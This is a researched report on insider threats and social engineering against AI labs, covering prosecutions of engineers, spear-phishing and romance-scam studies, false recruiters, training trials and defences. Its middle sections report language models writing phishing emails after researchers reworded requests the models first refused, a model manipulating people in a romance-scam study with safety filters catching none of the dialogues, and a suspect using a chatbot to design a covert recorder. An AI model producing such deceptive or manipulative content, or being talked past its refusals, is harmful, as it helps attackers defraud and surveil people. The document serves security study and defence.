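The theft also did not look like the work of an intelligence service. Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). But when he sentenced Ding on September 1, he described a "systematic, brazen effort". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the first is more worrying for a lab because even a feeble effort went undetected at Google for a year and a half.

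The court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay just over $189,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son and had already lost his career. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

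On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets. That ground does not require a finding about Ding's intentions towards the Chinese government, which the judge found unproven, so the sanctions add no evidence about them. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, but the indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

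### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, the company's security team found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors believe Alfozan had installed it about two days earlier. The recorder was sold on Amazon for $24, and OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*.

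Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan was not authorized to be there. The room had no camera at the time, but other cameras had filmed him nearby. By early October, a new camera in the room had recorded him apparently checking behind the television. OpenAI says it also used its own AI to identify him. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

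Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had asked an internal AI tool which rooms the company's leaders and outside partners used. He also allegedly asked it about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on September 9, he allegedly searched for internal messages about the visit. Investigators say that in the days before the installation, he used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to build a continuous recorder, trigger it by speech and encrypt its memory card.

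In a memorandum filed in October, prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently four days before his arrest. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that the royal urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative, and that Alfozan agreed but said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock had vested. The company had given him a $2.2 million equity grant on top of a $385,000 salary.

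The filing does not allege that the royal who invited Alfozan to change jobs also told him to plant a recorder or take information, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that prosecutors left the motive open in October, writing that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both.

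He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. His lawyers deny that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. Prosecutors emphasize his one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. But he was about to begin two months of parental leave, and his lawyers told the court that he had a US citizenship interview on November 6.

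### The November statements

Prosecutors' descriptions of the evidence changed within about a week in November, while the two sides were arguing over bail.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week before November 24 | Prosecutors | They knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent |
| November 20 | Defence | The government had admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent |
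| November 23 | Prosecutors | His computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens from OpenAI, many of which may discuss trade secrets |
| November 24 | Prosecutors | Investigators had recovered 540 recordings, and there was trade-secret material on his computer |
| November 25 | Prosecutors | His communications with Saudi officials give him an incentive to leave the country |

The first statement is a paraphrase in the Hindustan Times. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence's version, which is a smaller concession because "no new evidence" does not rule out evidence prosecutors already had. Prosecutors also replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was over.

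These statements may all be true. Trade-secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, so having secret material on a computer is not enough. Talking to foreign officials makes someone a foreign agent only if they have agreed to act under that government's direction or control. Still, prosecutors chose what to emphasise in order to keep a man in jail, and no defence expert or jury has yet examined the new claims.

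The most damaging material is in the November 23 court filing, in which prosecutors said that Alfozan had sorted the recordings by date, renamed them by content, made AI transcripts of some and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His phone held a photograph of a confidential document that appeared to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. The careful organization of the recordings suggests more than idle tinkering, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, was meant to receive them.

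The prosecutors' dates also suggest that someone was recording OpenAI's meetings for weeks before the security team noticed. Prosecutors describe recordings from throughout September but believe the device behind the television was installed around September 28, so most of the recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation. Investigators found a similar recorder in Alfozan's bag and photographs on his phone of at least one more concealed recorder.

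In October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail, citing a significant risk of flight and noting that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the full amount. On November 24 he agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan must pay $500,000, with three friends guaranteeing the rest, wear a GPS monitor and stay in the district. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The case included no espionage charge, and his remark was not a finding that no espionage took place. Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, had also questioned whether Alfozan should remain in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

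Prosecutors moved to revoke the release the next day, and the court set a hearing for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

If the allegations are true, OpenAI had several chances to notice something sooner:

- **Questions to the internal AI tool.** An engineer asked where executives met and what they had discussed with one particular government. The tool kept a record that helped investigators afterwards, but no public account mentions an alert at the time.
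- **Access to the room.** Someone without permission got in at least twice. Cameras outside recorded people passing, and nothing stopped him at the door.
- **The device itself.** A routine check found it after about two days. This was the control that worked, and it depended on a person looking behind a television.
- **Outside interests.** Alfozan was publicly listed as a partner at a Riyadh venture capital firm, and a Saudi minister attended a discussion that he hosted in September. Many engineers have open business ties of this kind, so on their own they say little about whether someone is a spy. They do give an employer a reason to ask about conflicts of interest.

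### Abouammo and Alzabarah at Twitter

The proof of a state connection was stronger in the Twitter case. Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. In 2014 and 2015 he looked up the private contact details behind accounts that criticised the Saudi government. An aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, gave him a luxury watch, and he later received hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, among other offences. The prosecution had a named official, payments, and searches that matched the official's interests. Ding's trial featured none of these, and the public allegations against Alfozan do not include any payment for information.

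Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who maintained Twitter's systems. According to the criminal complaint, he met the same aide in Washington in May 2015 and began looking at users' private data soon after returning to San Francisco. By November he had allegedly viewed more than 6,000 accounts, although his job did not require it. Twitter confronted him in December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has never stood trial, so the accusations remain unproven. Prosecutors cited his departure when they argued against bail for Alfozan.

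Employers seldom find out about a bribe, especially one paid into an account abroad, but they can detect a maintenance engineer opening thousands of user records, and they can remove the permission before anyone misuses it. Twitter neither noticed Alzabarah's activity nor removed his access for about six months. It then confronted him while he was still free to travel, which gave him the chance to leave the country. The FBI searched Ding's home a day before he was due to fly, and agents arrested Alfozan three days before his flight. A suspected insider may leave soon after the first interview, so a lab has good reason to preserve the evidence and call the authorities beforehand.

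### Three engineers and data sent to Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted the Silicon Valley engineers Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Prosecutors accuse them of taking trade secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other technology companies. They allegedly transferred the files to channels on a messaging platform, work devices at one another's employers, and Iran.

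According to the indictment, Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. She signed an affidavit that she had not shared confidential information outside the company. Prosecutors say the group then kept copying material by photographing computer screens. The night before a trip to Iran that December, she allegedly took about two dozen photographs of Khosravi's work screen, which showed another company's secrets. The photographs were later opened in Iran on a device linked to her.

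The charges are conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. Sending data to Iran does not prove that someone worked for its government, just as founding a company in Shanghai did not prove that someone worked for China's. An indictment also contains only the prosecution's account.

If the account is accurate, monitoring caught the file transfers, but photographing a screen with a phone left no transfer to detect. The case also involved people at different companies who trusted one another, so one firm's decision to cut off an employee did not protect the next firm. In August 2023, Google relied on a signed assurance from a suspected insider, four months before it accepted a false one from Ding. An affidavit may help in a later prosecution, but it has a poor record as a way of getting files back.

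### What a handful of cases can show

An insider appears in the public record only if the employer notices the misconduct, reports it to the authorities and keeps enough evidence, and prosecutors decide the case is worth bringing. Companies have reason not to report it, because they can avoid publicity by dismissing the person quietly.

The share of malicious insiders who are prosecuted depends on the rates of detection, reporting and charging multiplied together. In a hypothetical case where labs detect 30% of malicious insiders and report half of those, and half of the reported cases lead to charges, only 7.5% of insiders would reach court, or one prosecution for about every 13 insiders. If each rate were 80%, about 51% would reach court, or one prosecution for about every two insiders. The existing cases are consistent with either set of rates.

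The missing cases probably also differ from the visible ones. Ding sent files to accounts in his own name and got an intern to swipe his badge. A trained agent would be less likely to do either. Someone who draws out a technique at a conference dinner may leave no evidence at all, so courts are least likely to see the kind of loss that most worries the experts, in which people pass on algorithmic insights in conversation. None of the four cases involves stolen model weights, and OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan took any, but the labs might not have noticed such a theft.

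Investigators' focus also skews which cases are brought. An engineer with ties to China, Iran or Saudi Arabia who copies files may attract the FBI's attention, while a colleague who takes the same files to a rival in California may instead get a letter from a lawyer. The cases therefore cannot show that employees with such ties are more likely to steal. That would require knowing what share of them steal and what share of other employees do.

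Court records are much better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail. One case in which uploads went undetected for a year is enough to prove that a well-funded company with logs, analysts and restricted folders can miss them, but estimating how common such failures are takes a larger sample.

### Are Chinese spies already inside the labs?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has estimated a 90% chance that Chinese spies are inside the AI labs. No public criminal case confirms this. Ding's case comes closest, but the judge found no sign at trial that his Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government. The foreign contacts in Alfozan's case are Saudi.

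The estimate is less extreme than it may sound, because it could be right even if very few insiders were spies. Suppose 10,000 people have inside access across all the leading labs, and each has the same small, independent chance of being a Chinese spy. For a 90% chance of at least one spy somewhere, that individual chance need only be about one in 4,300. If the estimate instead means that each of three equally large labs has at least one spy, the individual chance must be about one in 1,000. These calculations don't show that the estimate is right.

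The lack of a proven case should lower the estimate by an amount that depends on how likely a spy would have been to end up in court by now. Starting from 90%:

| Chance that a spy would have led to a public case | Estimate after seeing no such case |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |

Someone who already believed Coxon's figure could reasonably keep most of that belief after seeing the court record. Someone who started at 50%, and thought a spy had a 10% chance of leading to a public case, would end at 47%. The record hardly changes either estimate, so the disagreement is about the starting estimates. Those estimates depend on how much China's intelligence services want the labs' secrets, how good they are at placing or recruiting people, and whatever Coxon saw at Anthropic that outsiders have not.

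RAND's 2024 scores lend some support to Coxon's view, since the experts gave the most capable states the top rating for getting an agent hired. But the rating is for a single attempt and doesn't show whether China has made any. Like Coxon's figure, it is also a judgement.

Ding's case shows why the small number of prosecutions does not necessarily mean that there are few spies, since labs may be bad at catching them. Google took 19 months to discover his theft, even though he was disorganised and his activity was already in its logs. The case also gives reason for caution about concluding that someone is a spy. All 12 jurors accepted that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government, but the judge then found that the evidence could not support that conclusion. People inside a lab, working from rumour and partial logs, could easily make the same mistake about a colleague who was only planning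 a start-up.

A high probability therefore seems reasonable as a planning assumption, but the public cases do not support the specific figure of 90%. The labs could narrow the range by publishing how many insider investigations they open each year, how many end in dismissal and how many they refer to the FBI. They could also hire people to copy marked files out of the company and report how long the security team takes to notice. This would measure the detection rate, which both sides currently have to guess.

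## Social engineering of staff

Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating a person into giving information or access. It lets a state adversary use staff who have no grievance, don't need money and would refuse outright to spy. Unlike Linwei Ding and Ahmad Abouammo, who knew what they were doing, the Ginco employee who ran a stranger's "pre-employment test" did not know they were helping an attacker.

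### How an approach unfolds

Attackers first have to decide whom to approach. American prosecutors described this stage in 2025, when they charged two Chinese nationals, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, with acting as unregistered agents of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's principal foreign intelligence service. According to the Justice Department (2025), Lai recruited Chen in about 2021 and later sent him to a naval installation in Washington State and a Navy recruitment centre in California. At the centre, Chen obtained personal information about recruits and appears to have passed it to an intelligence officer in China. He also contacted a Navy employee over social media and told the MSS about them. The MSS allegedly taught him how to engage future sailors and how to reduce his own risk of exposure. These allegations come from a criminal complaint, and both men are presumed innocent.

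If the allegations are accurate, the MSS was collecting the names of people who had no secrets yet but might have some in a few years. The man gathering the names was a permanent resident living in Oregon, who travelled to Guangzhou to discuss his pay and tasks. At a lab, the closest equivalents to the recruits' details are the names of interns, paper authors and workshop attendees, and much of this information is publicly available online.

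The first contact gives the target an ordinary reason to reply, such as a question about a paper, an invitation to speak or a job offer. It can also happen in person. Mint reports that in one scenario from OpenAI's staff training, the spy is another parent at the playground.

The contact then builds trust, often by offering praise, introductions or a fee for an hour's advice before asking for anything. The first requests are harmless, such as an opinion on published work or a guess about where the field is heading. They get the employee used to answering and show the contact what the employee is willing to discuss. After that, the contact asks for what they really want, such as an unpublished result, a document, a login code or a click on a link. The whole sequence can take years in a romance or happen within a single phishing email.

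Honest recruiters, investors and friends do most of these things too, so no single step identifies a spy. Stronger warning signs are questions that move from the employee's published work to the employer's unpublished work, a fee far above what the answer is worth, or a contact who prefers that colleagues don't hear about the exchange. Employees usually lose nothing by telling the security team about a contact while the requests are still harmless.

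### Targeted phishing

A phishing message tries to get its reader to click a link, open a file or enter a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person or a small group. In May 2024 the security firm Proofpoint reported a spear-phishing campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to a single leading American AI organisation. The sender posed as someone having trouble with an AI tool and attached a file that would give the attacker control of the reader's computer. That October, OpenAI said that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent spear-phishing emails to its employees' work and personal addresses. OpenAI's defences blocked the emails sent to work addresses before they arrived, but a lab has no such filter on its employees' private accounts.

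Writing a convincing personal email used to take a skilled person's time, and researchers have been measuring how much of that time language models save. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

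| Email | Share who clicked the link |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile before writing the email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The models sometimes refused to write the emails until the researchers reworded their request, but never refused the background research.

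With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The comparison with human experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email offering a research collaboration for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote a separate email for each person. A 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it isn't independent confirmation.

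A much larger trial gave humans and machines the same information. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university and found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of its 7,741 employees. Most of these people received an email that small, freely available models had researched and written. For 100 others, chosen at random, a researcher with phishing expertise spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email.

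| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Reported click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal, written by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other figures, it is 10.4%.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked less often. Among employees who did have public information, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and about 5% on the generic human one. Personalisation raised the click rate to roughly 1.5 to 2 times those figures.

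Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate for the hand-written emails is probably between 17% and 34%, well above the AI's. But the hand-written emails took nearly 12 hours of an expert's time, while the AI emails cost about three cents each. A real attacker might do better, because the models were far weaker than the best available now and the university had warned its staff a few weeks earlier that a phishing exercise was coming.

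Among people who received a personalized email written by AI, those with the most public information about them clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with more than 12% for everyone else. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details that made an email feel personal. A better model might keep those details, so the result is only weak evidence that well-known researchers are safer from these emails.

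An attacker sending phishing emails can usually use a click from any employee. If each email has a 10% chance of success and the chances are independent, five emails give a 41% chance of at least one click, and 20 give 88%.

### False recruiters and paid consulting

A job offer is a natural pretext in an industry where people change employers often, and it persuades targets to describe themselves. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence, had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company he set up. He received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances.

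Yeo then looked for people who were short of money or unhappy at work, and paid some of them to write reports. A State Department employee who was worried about finances after retirement wrote one about a serving cabinet member for $1,000 or $2,000. The sums were small and the work looked like ordinary consulting, which probably made the offers easier to accept than a bribe.

The same method might not seem unusual to an AI researcher. Investors and research firms routinely pay experts for an hour on the phone. Job interviewers often ask candidates how they solved a hard problem, and a truthful answer may describe their current employer's methods. The North Korean hacker who contacted Ginco's employee also posed as a recruiter, but did so to give the employee a reason to handle unfamiliar code.

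Founders face a similar risk at start-up competitions. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned that international pitch contests with Chinese backers often require entrants to share intellectual property and personal information, according to TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware*. Much of this sharing may be legal.

### Calls to the help desk

IT help desk staff restore access for people who have lost it, so they can often override security protections. In August 2023 a caller to the help desk of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, allegedly obtained new passwords just by asking for them. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran the desk, for $380 million in damages. It alleges that Cognizant's staff reset an employee's login protections without checking who was calling. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services,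 which it performed reasonably, and blames Clorox's security for the damage.

The caller in that case only had to sound like a colleague who needed help. Attackers can now also imitate a particular colleague. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of how criminals use AI, describes a Hong Kong case in which an employee joined a video meeting with someone who appeared to be their company's chief financial officer. The faces and voices were fake, and the company lost more than $25 million. Employees who have learned to distrust badly written emails may still be deceived by a video call like this one.

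### Romantic approaches

Evidence about seduction in the technology industry consists mostly of anecdotes from security professionals. TechSpot relays an October 2025 report in *The Times* in which a former counterintelligence officer described a Russian operative who married an American aerospace employee and ran a long-term intelligence operation. An official called the practice "so prevalent" but gave no count. James Mulvenon, chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting, told the newspaper about a large number of LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women. Some may be intelligence approaches and some may be ordinary spam. A policy of suspecting Chinese women would be unfair to many people in AI and would miss operatives who didn't fit the description.

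AI can now do some of the slow work of building trust that humans used to do themselves. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human and with a language model imitating human texting habits, believing both were people. The participants trusted the model more, and 46% (about ten people) did what it eventually asked, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) adds that the conversations lasted a week and that popular safety filters caught none of the scam dialogues.

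*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four larger preregistered experiments in which AI was also more persuasive than skilled people. The conversations lasted at most ten turns, and the human persuaders couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept them from using AI-written text, but also gave them less time to compose messages than a real recruiter would have.

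### The Jensen Huang affair

Romantic relationships can lead staff to disclose secrets. Benjamin Bishop, a retired US Army officer working as a defence contractor in Hawaii, pleaded guilty in 2014 to giving classified information to a Chinese woman with whom he was in a relationship. He was sentenced to more than seven years in prison.

On October 29, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang of gathering information for Beijing, according to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026). US officials say she had contact with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The Chinese government calls the allegations "purely unsubstantiated", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO, suspected spy Alice Huang still*. Reuters could not verify the allegations and has been unable to reach her, according to The Korea Times' *US senators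 grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026).

On November 12 the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the FBI was investigating and that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*. CNN reported the same day that officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. Singapore had investigated her for suspected commercial offences, not espionage. Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair* reported in mid-November that nobody faced charges.

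Jensen Huang disputes that Alice Huang was a Chinese asset. In remarks prepared for Congress and printed in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says he did not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese*, he said he had not believed she was a spy and that the government had never warned him about her. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information. By his account, their relationship began in late 2024 and ended in late 2025 or early 2026.

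He had resigned in November because, he told the committee, he had an affair with an Nvidia executive who reported to him, which broke the company's code of conduct. Nvidia's board voted to reinstate him on November 22, ten days after the company announced his departure, following assurances from the Trump administration that his return posed no national-security risk. In early November the board had said it had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised. It is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him.

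WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes what troubled senators of both parties, who found his account hard to believe. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Huang's relationship with his contact from the company continued, and he could not recall whether he had discussed the ban with her. She called him for help when the Singaporean authorities detained her. After leaving Megaspeed, she asked him for a job at Nvidia, and he asked his team to speak to her, but Nvidia did not hire her.

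Either an intelligence officer cultivating a source or a businesswoman in the same industry who was in a relationship with a powerful man might do all of this, so these facts are weak evidence either way. A company can act without deciding whether an employee's partner is a spy. If the partner works for a customer, the company can keep the employee out of decisions about that customer. But it has to know about the relationship, and Huang acknowledged that he had not told the board, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026).

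### Hiring under a false identity

North Korea has large numbers of IT workers apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names, and most of their wages go to the regime. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the country where the worker claims to live, and an accomplice there keeps it switched on so that the worker can control it from abroad.

KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired such a worker as a software engineer. The applicant had passed four video interviews. The background check found no problems because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4's monitoring system detected malicious software loading on the new laptop, and staff isolated the machine within about half an hour. The company says it lost no data.

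Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept dozens of these laptops in her home, helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, including a Silicon Valley technology firm. The scheme brought in over $17 million, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. That December, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that they increasingly sought jobs in AI and machine learning.

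Most of these workers seem to want a salary, and many do the job they were hired for, but they have the same access as genuine employees. In June 2025 US prosecutors alleged that members of another such scheme had accessed export-controlled technical data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A state that wanted secrets more than wages could use the same method with fewer, better-prepared applicants.

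### Does training help?

Companies usually respond to social engineering by training their staff. Many run an annual course and send fake phishing emails, with a short lesson for anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months in 2023.

In the trial, the hospital randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950. Everyone received one fake phishing email a month, drawn from ten designs. In four of the groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson with either general advice or advice tailored to the email, presented as a page to read or an interactive exercise. Those in the control group saw only an error message.

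On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a notice about holiday policy. Training made almost no difference to how many people clicked on the holiday notice. Employees who had recently completed the annual course, which used KnowBe4's material, did not click less than those who had taken it long before.

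A reduction of 1.7 percentage points does little against an attacker who needs only one person to click. If it cut each recipient's chance of clicking from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one of 20 recipients clicked would fall only from 88% to 82%. Many employees are also susceptible. About 10% of UC San Diego Health's staff clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month.

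Part of the explanation is that few employees read the lessons through. More than half the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of the lessons. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. The lesson may have worked, or conscientious people may be more likely to finish it, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

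*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months when staff received regular fake emails with immediate feedback. Click rates can also fall because later emails are less tempting or because staff are away, and the study's design reduced these problems without eliminating them. Ho and colleagues argue that measuring how much of such a fall is due to training requires an untrained control group that receives the same emails. Their review of earlier trials includes one with 14,000 employees in which the trained group did worse than the control group.

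What training teaches may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility to phishing more than teaching further rules for spotting it. Some employees also have more to learn than others. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about 25% of successful phishing attempts, so their rate per person was at least three times that of their colleagues. A lab that has quickly added thousands of people has many employees who don't yet know what a normal request looks like.

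### How far the trials apply to a patient state

None of these trials tested an attack by a skilled intelligence service with months to spend on one person. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers befriend someone for a year to see whether that person gives away a secret. The phishing trials counted clicks on a single email, and a click does not always give the attacker anything. The participants were students, university staff and hospital workers. AI lab employees may be more wary, and their employers may have better technical defences.

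The results suggest that extra effort helps the attacker. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, seven minutes of an expert's attention more than doubled the click rate of an automated email. A state can spend weeks on a target, use a real company or person as cover, and try another employee if the first doesn't respond. The trials suggest that even low-effort approaches often work. It seems reasonable to assume that a state's best efforts against the same people would work more often, though how much more often is unknown.

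The training results transfer less well. They show that a brief lesson does little to stop people clicking on a tempting email at work. Nobody in these trials met a false recruiter, so the results don't show whether an employee who had heard about false recruiters would recognise one.

### Defences that don't rely on suspicion

A hardware login key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when signing in. It produces a cryptographic response that works only for the genuine website's address, so an attacker who fools the employee with a copy of the login page can't use that response to sign in to the real site. A six-digit code from a phone offers less protection, because the attacker can collect it through the fake page and enter it on the real one within seconds.

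In July 2022 at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages linking to a false login page. Three of them typed in their passwords, the mistake that training aims to prevent, but the attackers still couldn't get in because every Cloudflare employee had a hardware key. A very similar campaign at about the same time succeeded against another company, Twilio. Google said in 2018 that it had confirmed no takeovers of work accounts through phishing among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring keys in early 2017. These are the companies' own reports and not controlled trials, but the results are what we would expect, because a stolen password isn't enough to log in without the key.

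Calling back on a known number serves the same purpose for phone and video calls. The employee ends the call, looks up the supposed caller in the company directory and rings them. This works even against a perfect imitation because nobody has to judge the voice or the face. In the Hong Kong case, one call to the real chief financial officer would probably have exposed the fraud. The rule has to cover calls that appear to come from senior executives, since impostors are most likely to imitate them. Staff must also be able to follow it without fear of annoying the boss.

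| Approach | Defence that depends on vigilance | Defence that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing for a password | Noticing the false web address | Hardware login key |
| Impostor calling the help desk | Noticing that the caller seems wrong | Calling back on a known number before any reset |
| Recruiter sending a coding test | Doubting the recruiter | Work computers that run only approved software |
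| Applicant with a false identity | Noticing oddities in a video interview | Checking identity in person before handing over a laptop |
| Friendly or romantic questions | Noticing where the questions lead | None that covers conversation, though compartmentalization limits what the employee can reveal |

Each technical defence leaves a gap. A hardware key protects the login, but Ginco's attackers used stolen session cookies, so they didn't need to log in. A key also gives little protection if the help desk will register a new one for anyone who phones to say they have lost theirs. An in-person identity check would stop a North Korean worker who uses a stolen name, but not an agent who applies under their own.

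Language models may improve email filters. In Czybik and colleagues' tests, a university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could have been as high as 15%, which would be too high for a working inbox.

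Staff vigilance is the only early defence against a patient contact who never sends a suspicious link. It is more useful when a lab relies on staff to report approaches than when it expects each of them to resist. An attacker who approaches ten employees needs only one to respond. But if each employee has a 20% chance of reporting the approach, independently of the others, there is an 89% chance that the security team receives at least one report and can warn the rest.

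## Past spies and the limits of background checks

Vetting is meant to find people who would knowingly give secrets away, not those who might be tricked into it. The best evidence on how well it works comes from the US government, which has vetted millions of people and studied the ones who spied anyway.

The Defense Department set up PERSEREC, its personnel security research centre, in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker turned out to have sold codes to the Soviet Union for well over a decade. The centre keeps a database of American citizens who spied or tried to, compiled mainly from public sources. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) groups the 209 people in the database by the date their espionage began.

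| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Naturalised citizens | 21% | 16% | 34% |
| Business or professional connections abroad | 18% | 19% | 58% |
| No security clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |

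Many spies had more than one motive. Of the 67 most recent, 37 were motivated at least partly by money and 30 by divided loyalties, meaning they put another country or cause ahead of the United States. Researchers inferred these motives from press reports and court papers, so the figures are approximate.

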